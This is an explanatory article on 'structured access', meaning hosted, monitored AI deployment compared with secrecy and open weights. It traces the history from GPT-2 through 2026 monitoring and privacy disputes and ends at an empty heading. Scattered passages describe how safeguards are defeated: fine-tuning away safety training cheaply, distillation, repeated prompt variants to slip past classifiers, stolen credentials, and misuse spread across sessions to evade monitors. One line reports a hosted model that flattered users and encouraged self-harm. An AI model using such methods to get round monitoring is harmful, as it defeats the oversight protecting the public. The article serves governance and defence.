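# Structured access: governing AI by controlling how people use a model instead of handing it over

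## What is structured access, and how does it differ from secrecy and from open release?

Structured access is a way of deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it on set terms. Users send requests to a server and get answers back. The developer can decide who may use the model and for what, watch for abuse, change the terms and cut people off. ChatGPT broadly works this way.

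A developer also has two simpler options. It can keep a model secret, so that nobody outside benefits from it or studies it, or it can publish the model for anyone to download and give up most of its control over what happens to it. The case for structured access depends on there being workable options between these two, and identifying them requires knowing what a developer gives people when it releases a model.

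### Models, weights and hosted requests

Developers train a modern AI model on examples instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

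Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the file for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published, takes up about 405 gigabytes in a reduced-precision format. It fits easily on a large hard drive, so copying it costs little. But running the model takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of the servers around them.

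Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples; a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline dangerous requests, and other people can use it to undo that teaching. Distillation trains another model on the first model's answers, so the engineer never touches the original weights. Sometimes very few answers are enough. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one.

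Suppose someone asks a chatbot on their phone to plan three days in Lisbon. The app sends the request to a data centre, where the provider's software checks the account and may screen the text for forbidden content. The model then writes an itinerary using its weights, the numbers that store patterns learned in training, which stay on the provider's computers. Another filter may screen the answer before it is sent back, and the provider can keep a record of the exchange. This arrangement, in which the traveller receives the itinerary but not the weights, is called hosted access. A company that wants the same service inside its own product sends its requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. If the traveller had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it at home, all of the computation would have happened on their own machine,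 and no provider would have received the request.

### Use controls and the controls that protect them

Later authors cite the definition of structured access in Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). In it, a developer sets up "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" through engineering and often paperwork. The arrangement must prevent the user from causing harm with the system, deliberately or by accident, and from getting around its limits by altering the system or building a similar one. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API from 2020.

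Shevlane sorts the developer's measures into two categories. One category, use controls, governs who may use the system, for what, and with which of its capabilities. Some use controls are part of the software, and others are part of the procedure for granting access. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control. It could instead ask applicants what they want the model for and reject those who want diagnoses. This procedural control is more precise, because a medical historian could still use a model that has its medical vocabulary.

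Modification and reproduction controls stop users from changing the model or making their own version of it. A developer can withhold the weights and training code and defend its servers against thieves. It can also cap requests per user, which slows distillation.

Use controls do not last long without this second family of controls. A filter that blocks requests for malware, for example, is separate software that runs beside the model, so anyone who has the weights can choose not to run it. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands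 of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Procedural controls fail if an approved applicant can copy the model, because the copy can then reach people the developer never vetted. And if the developer publishes its training code and data, a well-funded group can repeat the training without the safety measures.

Use controls fail less completely the deeper they are built into a model. If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model never learns the capability, and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues find in their survey that filtering works best for whole scientific domains and poorly for simpler dispositions, such as a habit of refusing. They leave open whether it can work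 at all where the harmful and useful skills are nearly the same, as with attacking and defending computer systems. They conclude that an attacker with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim for open weights is therefore to increase the data and effort required.

### Why publishing half a model does not work

Shevlane argues that when a technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, a developer cannot allow only the beneficial ones by choosing how much information to release, anywhere between secrecy and openness. Any amount of know-how that is enough for the beneficial uses is also enough for the harmful ones. Selective disclosure works better for facts. For example, a government can state how many warheads it has and keep their location secret.

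Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about its offensive output, so they published the model without the code that produces text. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive output. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 had a similar weakness. The company first released only smaller versions, reasoning that these would write less convincing fake news, but a smaller model is worse at everything, and anyone could modify the versions it published. Shevlane therefore classifies GPT-2 as selective disclosure, not structured access.

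His solution relies on a model being both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without making its holder the owner. This also avoids two other problems with disclosure: nobody can take information back, and its recipients can pass it on.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares structured access to hosted models with full secrecy, open weights, and a less common arrangement in which a developer sends the weights to recipients it has approved.

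| | Full secrecy | Hosted structured access | Weights for approved recipients | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it? | The developer's staff | Users whom the developer admits, on its own or a partner's servers | Each recipient, on its own machines | Anyone with the hardware |
| Who can inspect it? | The developer's staff | Users see outputs; the developer may show chosen researchers more | Each recipient, down to the weights | Anyone |
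| Who can modify it? | The developer's staff | The developer; users only through a fine-tuning service, if it offers one | Each recipient, whatever the licence forbids | Anyone |
| Who can pass it on? | Nobody, short of a leak or theft | Users can share outputs and logins, but not the model | Each recipient can copy the file, in breach of contract or not | Anyone |
| Who can monitor its use? | The developer | The developer or its hosting partner | The recipient; the developer depends on its reports | Nobody centrally |
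| Who can recall it? | The developer, which has nothing outside to recall | The developer, for one user or for all | The developer can end the licence, but copies may remain | Nobody |

The arrangements differ most in the bottom two rows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after people download the weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe use, adaptation or redistribution. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show the difference in recall. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from a single site. Sites can delist a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this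 does hinder casual misusers, but delisting does not remove the copies that people already have.

The column on approved recipients is the least settled, because developers can build controls into the copies they send out. Shevlane lists several techniques, such as encrypting the weights so that the model works only with a secret key, issuing licence keys that expire, or engineering the model so that any change to its weights ruins its performance. A self-driving car needs controls like these because it cannot rely on an internet connection. So structured access does not strictly require the developer to host the model. But Shevlane calls imposing it on a user's own computer an uphill struggle, and the developer still cannot see what the user does.

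### Finding software flaws under each arrangement

Skill at finding software flaws helps engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. In 2026, this skill came under three of the four arrangements.

Early that year Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had an unannounced model called Claude Mythos. Outsiders learned of it, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to stealthily spot cybersecurity issues for rivals*, because unpublished information about it was in a publicly accessible database. As long as the model stayed inside the company, outsiders could not use it to attack anyone, but banks and browser makers could not use it to check their own code either. Secrecy can also fail, as it did here, although the leak exposed information about Mythos and not its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December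 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

In April Anthropic moved to hosted, vetted use. Under Project Glasswing it gave selected organisations access to a preview version for tasks such as detecting vulnerabilities and testing their own defences. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them, and reports that Anthropic had no plan to make the preview generally available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, by the company's own count, roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that it was adding about 150 organisations. Hosted access can also be open to many more users. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes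 OpenAI's plan to extend Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of people who want stronger defensive capabilities, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Nobody seems to have tried giving the weights of a model this strong to approved recipients. If Anthropic had sent the weights to the same 50 partners, a bank could have scanned its source code without showing it to another company, and could have fine-tuned the model on its own systems. But Anthropic would have seen none of the requests. It would also have relied on 50 security departments to protect the weights, and one careless or disloyal employee with access to the file would have been enough for it to lose control of the model. A milder version of this arrangement does exist for smaller models. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes open weights for the lowest tier, API access for the larger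 models and, in selected cases, licensed copies for organisations that pass a review of their security, deployment and policies.

The nearest open-weight case is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. British and American government institutes tested it together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it performed well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks but ahead of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations. Any small firm with the hardware can use such a model to look for flaws in its own systems, but intruders can use it to look for the same flaws. How much this undercuts a programme like Glasswing depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute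 (AISI), found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier.

### Solaiman's gradient of release

The best-known classification of release options is Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system but harder for the developer to control its risks.

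In Irene Solaiman's gradient of release levels, full secrecy is the fully closed level. Structured access to hosted models covers the hosted and API levels, and she notes that the API level suits it. Open weights count as downloadable. The fully open level requires more, including the training data, and most models loosely called open source do not reach it. Weights released only to approved recipients also count as downloadable, which is odd because the two kinds of release differ so much in who gets the weights.

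Staged release is a schedule for widening access to a model, rather than a fixed level of access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records 264 days between the announcement of GPT-2 and the release of its largest weights. Kimi K3 became available through hosted access on 16 July 2026, and its weights were published eleven days later, on 27 July. Developers can also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

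The gradient shows which parts of a system the developer makes available and through what channel, but not who the users are or what they have agreed to. Two models can both sit at the API level when one is open to any customer with a credit card and the other is open to 50 organisations after a review. Solaiman's text treats gated or public access as a further choice that the developer makes on top of the hosted, API or downloadable form, and warns that gating works badly for downloads because researchers share files within their circles. But this choice does not appear on the gradient itself, which is the part people usually reproduce.

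Toh and Jain go further. They argue that both the gradient and structured access describe what a developer ships, and that neither settles who may have a given capability, which they would let regulators decide. This criticism is fair to the gradient, at least as a diagram, but less fair to Shevlane. His controls on use start with who may use the system and for what purpose, though he leaves open who should decide.

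Solaiman later found a different gap in her scheme. She and her colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* that making a component available does not make it usable. A laboratory without $200,000 of chips can do little with a downloadable model the size of Llama 3.1, whereas a good chat window can let millions of people use a closed model, including malicious users with few technical skills.

### Public behaviour and private weights

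Shevlane rejects some people's objection that structured access is just secrecy, and later practice has partly supported him. Outsiders can learn a good deal about how a model behaves without its weights. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane points to researchers who measured GPT-3's truthfulness and biases using only the API. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and risks, for Mythos on the day it declined to release the model.

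Structured access can also allow researchers to study a model's internals. Shevlane proposes that they submit analysis code to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ranks levels of access for outside testers, and judges that letting them look inside the model, with full supporting information, probably gives the most accurate risk assessments. The weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout. Conversely, a developer can publish its weights and say very little about the data and code behind them.

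Structured access does not guarantee transparency, because the developer chooses what to reveal and outside checking is hard when few people can use the model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* raises the concern that, with closed programmes such as Glasswing, the public cannot tell whether the model reduced the total work of securing software or moved it onto the people who maintain the code. Each of the ten thousand flaws still needs someone to repair it.

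Private weights alone are not structured access. A fully secret model has private weights but no users. A hosting company could guard its weights closely and still accept anonymous customers, screen nothing and keep no logs, so it would have modification controls but no use controls. Kimi K3's weights were private for eleven days, which limited what users could do with the model during that time.

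A provider that intends to enforce its rules can still leave a way around them on its own servers. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its developer's fine-tuning service, although the weights never left the developer's possession. Unlike a publisher of open weights, the developer could still notice the modified version and shut it down.

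## Where did the idea come from?

In 2019, people who worried about the misuse of AI models were asking which parts of a research project a laboratory should publish. By 2022, some of them were asking on what terms a laboratory should let people use a model that it keeps. The practice came before the theory. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to approved customers in June 2020, and Shevlane named the arrangement "structured access" in January 2022.

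### GPT-2 and the question of what to publish

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, it could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the abuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It published a much smaller version, 8% of the full model's size according to MIT Technology Review.

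OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it wanted a debate on "publication norms", meaning shared expectations about when and how researchers should publish work that others could misuse. Biologists and computer security researchers already had such debates.

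In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, and planned to study the effects after each stage. It published the next larger version and sent the two largest to partners who were studying misuse. OpenAI released a still larger version in August and the full model in November.

OpenAI's partners reported mixed results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The medium model scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to publish the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed that extremists could use it to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the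 detector alone.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the staged release worked, because OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The delay may have helped, or the model may have been less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared.

Shevlane (2022) classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure in *Structured access to AI capabilities*, and the partners' results support his reasons. The larger models were more worrying because their text was more convincing, but honest users also want convincing text, and the Middlebury team produced its propaganda by modifying the model. Staging was also limited because, although OpenAI said in August that misuse of the newest version might change its plans for the full one, it could not take back the version it had just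 published.

### Publication norms

The most thorough work to come out of the debate OpenAI had asked for was the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The Partnership, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and outside groups, had worked on the question with OpenAI since 2019. Its paper makes six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Researchers should state what a paper contributes, why they did the work, what might follow from it and how much computing it took. Conferences should send risky papers to a separate panel from several disciplines, which could ask the authors to cut passages, release in stages or share code only with vetted people.

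The Partnership had consulted widely and found little agreement. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work lay outside their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Biology offered a discouraging precedent. The American government's biosecurity advisory board once recommended cutting parts of a study, then reversed itself after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether they would have complied. The Partnership also saw that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding code for safety or to protect its property.

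Its recommendations deal mainly with the moment of publication. The Partnership conceded that AI often has no clear line between sharing research and deploying a product, but it left deployment for later work. By then OpenAI had been running GPT-3 as a hosted service for eleven months.

Later in 2021, a large group of Stanford researchers addressed access more directly. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, they proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early. Auditors picked by the developer may fear losing their access if they share unflattering results, and a board would remove that worry.

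### Structured transparency

Shevlane's other starting point was research on privacy. He traces the idea of structured transparency to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2019 and to Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. For example, a guard can use a bomb-sniffing dog to learn whether a bag is safe without learning anything else about its contents. A secret ballot gives the public the count without revealing anyone's vote.

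Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles to building such systems.

- **Copying.** Someone who receives information can usually do what they like with it.
- **Bundling.** It is hard to share one fact without others. A driver's licence proves its holder's age to a doorman and also shows him everything else on the card.
- **Recursive oversight.** A trusted third party can hold the information and release only what is needed, but then somebody has to watch the third party.

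They are optimistic about solving the bundling and oversight problems, since cryptographic methods can let a service process data it cannot read. They think the copying problem can never be fully solved.

All three problems recur with AI models. Publishing a model is an extreme case of copying, and its weights bundle all its capabilities, including unwanted ones. A developer that keeps the model and reads its users' requests becomes the third party that someone else must oversee, which is one reason for the later objection that structured access centralises power.

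According to Shevlane, structured transparency covers what a person may know about an AI system, while structured access also covers what the person can do with it.

### GPT-3 becomes a service

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI announced its API, which ran models from the GPT-3 family. Developers had to apply for access. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the service would begin as a free two-month private beta. Before a developer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed its purpose, users and risks.

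OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Many of the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used them, and an API would make them available to smaller ones. Hosting the models also made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would build, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with a few users and widen access than to publish a model and lose the ability to adjust. VentureBeat's launch report, *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, quotes this last reason, so OpenAI does not seem to have added it when it revised the announcement that September.

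Of these, only revenue and control over misuse are reasons to withhold the weights. The cost of running a large model is a reason to offer a hosted service, but OpenAI could have done that and published the weights as well. Revenue and control over misuse both favoured the API, so the decision cannot show which mattered more to the company. The Next Web's report opened by contrasting OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold a text generator for fear of misuse with its new plan to sell one to businesses.

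Shevlane's other early example, a smaller one, is Google Cloud's Vision API, a service that analyses images. It could recognise faces, but only those of a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use the feature. Because the software ran on Google's servers, Google controlled the list of faces. If Google had published the software, customers could presumably have used their own lists.

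### Information and tool

Philosophers of software noted that a program is both a text people can read and something that works like a machine. Shevlane starts from this observation to argue that a model is both information and a tool. Publishing a model's weights gives people both the information and the tool.

People debating publication norms assumed that sharing AI meant handing over information, and asked how much to hand over. Shevlane argues that no amount would allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones, and that after handing over information, the developer cannot take it back or stop recipients from sharing it.

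Shevlane links the difficulty of recalling a released model to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. A developer that lets people use a model but keeps the information behind it can still withdraw or narrow access when harm appears. It can also share only the model's results, which doesn't require an interface. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the structure of COVID-19 proteins, but not the model itself.

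He therefore wants developers to ask "how should access to this technology be structured?" instead of asking mainly what to share and what to conceal.

### Does the argument go through?

Shevlane's example against selective disclosure, Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, shows only that withholding a part fails when the part is easy to replace, as DialoGPT's missing code was. By contrast, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, which were expensive to reproduce, for nine months.

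Still, DialoGPT does show that partial disclosure selects for effort and skill. Shevlane concedes that people determined enough to find the missing code may, on average, be more responsible than the rest, but a skilled propagandist can find it as easily as a skilled linguist. The obstacle may be enough to stop bored teenagers, but it is no use against the people OpenAI worried about in 2019.

The claim that no level of disclosure allows only good uses is also too broad. The Partnership on AI points to papers that demonstrate attacks on or with AI systems and are meant to warn others without giving attackers the means. Defenders can often act just on knowing that an attack exists, so an edited paper can help them more than it helps attackers. Shevlane's claim holds where honest and dishonest users need the same working capability. This is mostly the case with general-purpose language models,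 since someone drafting a newsletter and someone drafting disinformation both need fluent text.

Hosting the model does not separate these two people either. GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers could write the same propaganda as a downloaded copy. But the developer can see a request, refuse it and change the rules later, and the result depends on how well it can tell the requests apart. So the argument establishes that a developer can control the use of a hosted model in ways it cannot control a published one, but not that the control will work.

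A tool can't be completely separated from information about how it works. Shevlane compares a model's users to an alien who drives a car and learns something about how it works without seeing the blueprints. GPT-3's users could learn that its abilities were achievable, and that it continued a passage instead of filling gaps in the middle. Distillation goes further, because a rival can train its own model on the tool's output. The argument for structured access is strongest on recall and onward sharing, because both problems come from users having copies of the model, and users of a hosted model don't have one.

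### A shorter name and the first replies

Shevlane called the approach "structured capability access" (SCA) in the first version of the paper, from 13 January 2022. The revision of 11 April shortened this to "structured access" in the title and throughout the abstract, which is otherwise identical. The longer name was clumsy, but it made clear that users get the capabilities and not the model.

Shevlane also wrote a summary for the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group where he worked. Someone posted a link to it on an online forum, where the replies were mostly practical. One commenter asked how much structured access would cost a laboratory compared with publishing the model. They thought that thorough monitoring could take a lot of labour, and that people with forbidden purposes would hide them. Another replied that software could do much of the monitoring, but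 agreed that a user's queries and the model's answers will not always reveal the user's purpose.

Shevlane anticipated part of the cost problem. He acknowledges in the paper that hosting may be too burdensome for academic laboratories, and suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers, as GitHub does for code. One forum commenter similarly suggested an open-source system for structured access that any laboratory could install.

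Shevlane hoped that outside scientists would be able to study the inner workings of hosted models, which takes specialised software. One commenter replied that good research tools are hard to build, that organisations may be reluctant to share them, and that making them usable by outsiders takes more work. The commenter asked whether anyone could buy a subscription to Anthropic's tools for looking inside a model.

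## How does a developer restrict what a hosted model is used for?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, but it has to work out which ones to refuse. It can do this before the customer has typed anything, while the model is answering, and days later, when a member of staff reads what the customer wrote.

### One customer, step by step

Suppose Marta looks after the computers of a small accounting firm and wants to use a hosted model to understand a newly announced flaw in the firm's mail server. She opens an account with the model's developer and accepts its terms, including a usage policy that forbids certain purposes, such as breaking into other people's computers, but allows her to look after her firm's own. At this point, the developer has no evidence of her intentions beyond her agreement to the terms. Later, the account will let the developer link her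 requests to one another and cut off her access if necessary.

A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, may check a user's question for signs of forbidden use. The question then goes to the model, which the developer has trained to decline some requests. Developers can also apply different safeguards to the same model for different customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly around computer attacks and biology, which let the company offer it more broadly.

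Besides answering or refusing a message, a developer can use a router, software that chooses which model handles it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes one that sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to models OpenAI considers better at responding to them.

A second classifier may check the answer before Marta sees it, since a harmless-looking question can draw out dangerous details. A rate limit caps how many requests she can send in a given time. She will probably never notice it, but someone running thousands of automated queries will.

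The developer may also record how customers use the model. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect someone from harm. The logs can contain the customer's text, the model's answers and the classifiers' results. If an exchange looks suspicious, a reviewer may read it and then do nothing, warn the customer or close the account.

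Shevlane's distinction between software-level and procedural controls helps explain why developers use so many layers. Trained refusals and classifiers are software-level controls, which act on every request within moments but usually have little information beyond the text. The contract, the review and the ban are procedural. They are slow and expensive, but a reviewer can consider facts outside the text, such as Marta's job. Rate limits and logs are also software, but they mostly support the procedures by slowing down suspicious customers or giving reviewers a record to read.

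### From approving applications to monitoring everyone

OpenAI relied much more on procedure when it first offered GPT-3. According to Shevlane, it considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including writing social media posts, case by case, based on factors such as how sensitive the subject was.

The company also wanted applications to be narrow. It discouraged outside developers from building an open-ended chatbot on GPT-3, but its documentation suggested that a chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. A developer could create such a limit by placing a few sample exchanges in front of each user's question, in the hope that GPT-3 would continue the pattern. In Shevlane's example, one sample showed the chatbot declining to answer a question about an American election because it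 only answered questions about mathematics.

Narrow applications also made monitoring easier. OpenAI would have had good reason to investigate if an approved mathematics tutor had started answering questions about mail servers, even if no single question was dangerous. Such questions would not be unusual for a general-purpose assistant.

OpenAI now offers the general public an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT, with a free plan. In 2020, a developer needed OpenAI's approval before its application could go live. Case-by-case vetting is now mainly for the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced help with finding software flaws. Under OpenAI's 2026 rules, a customer needs prior approval to have its content left out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Customers who get this exemption become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

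Approval in advance depends on applicants telling the truth about their plans and sticking to them. Staff also have to review every application, including the harmless ones, which would be impractical for a service with millions of users. Open sign-up avoids that work, but it lets in people a reviewer might have turned away, so the developer has to find them among all the other users.

### Why an accurate classifier still raises mostly false alarms

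Harmful requests are hard to find because they are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it flags 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

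The classifier has missed only one of the hundred harmful requests, but only about one in every 102 requests it flags is harmful, because its small error rate applies to an enormous number of harmless requests.

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged request, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours, or a day's work for more than a hundred people. Each of them would find about one real case a day, after reading around a hundred innocent people's messages. They will probably start to assume that the next request is innocent too.

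The developer could block every flagged request automatically, without review. This would do little harm to most users, who can rephrase a wrongly blocked question or look up the answer elsewhere. Closing accounts automatically would be much worse. If the filter wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests at random, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

A classifier that looks for computer attacks will raise most of its false alarms on people who write about computer attacks, and many of those people work in defence. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests concern computer security and all the false alarms fall among them, the classifier will wrongly stop one in ten of those requests. Marta would then find the service unreliable for the work she needs it for, while her colleagues in accounts would notice no problem.

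For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the classifier's false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, while it still caught the same share of harmful requests. But a developer that makes a classifier less sensitive to reduce false alarms will usually miss more harmful requests.

The classifier is still useful. A flagged request is nearly a thousand times more likely to be harmful than one picked at random, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely, though a poor reason to punish anyone. How the developer should respond also depends on the harm it fears. Refusing 10,000 innocent questions might be reasonable if it stops 99 serious attempts to make a biological weapon, but not if it stops 99 requests for rude poems.

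The example also treats requests as independent, but an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic describes people who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, then 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. But the same person would also set off nearly 300 alarms. By counting alarms per account, a developer can easily find an attacker who would get through if each request were judged separately.

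A second classifier reading the same text would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. The account's past requests add new information that can distinguish a legitimate user from an intruder who asks the same question, so the developer needs some record of them.

### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" of AI models over the preceding months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved login credentials stolen from business customers. A thief using these credentials looks to the developer like a trusted customer, so checks at sign-up do not help. Anthropic concludes that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts.

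OpenAI has reached the same view. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Either conversation could be Marta's. Together they look more like someone planning a break-in, although Marta might well ask both questions too.

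Both companies make these admissions while introducing new monitoring systems, so they have some reason to stress the limits of the old ones. The admissions are still somewhat credible, because they are awkward for companies that sell the models and the two rivals agree. Neither announcement gives a catch rate or false alarm rate for the new system, so readers cannot replace the illustrative figures above with real ones.

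In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and finds that fifteen rest on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. He assesses resistance to attack separately, and finds the fifteen ready only where the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. He also finds that controls on the platform around a model can survive the fine-tuning that removes its built-in safeguards.

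Ansari's ratings are judgements based on published research and vendors' documents. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty and agreed on five. They rated the other two one step more cautiously, so the count of fifteen may be slightly too high.

Developers' safeguards differ a great deal. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards barely worked, and even the more careful companies do not claim that checks on single requests will stop a patient and well-resourced attacker.

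### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring over time requires somebody to store what customers write, which may include medical records, legal advice or the source code of an unreleased product. In 2022, Shevlane left open the question of how a developer could respect users' privacy while checking that they followed the rules. Ansari notes that this conflict is greater for models in use than for training runs, because monitoring individual requests means monitoring individual people.

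Some business customers had already negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider processes a request and runs its automatic checks but does not keep the text. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements so that it can enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires the company to report such material.

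On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered those models. Consumer accounts were unaffected, because Anthropic already kept their data. By default, none of the company's staff could read the text. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

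Many customers disliked the rule. For a bank or a law firm, any storage of its data by a third party is a problem, however few people can read it. Customers told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data can require them to notify all of their own clients and rewrite contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see certain information, such as legally privileged documents. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests.

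OpenAI took a different approach. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. When the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but not the text. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

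This weakened Anthropic's case for its rule, but not its case for storing data. Both companies agreed that someone had to keep the text for a while, but disagreed about whether it had to be the developer.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

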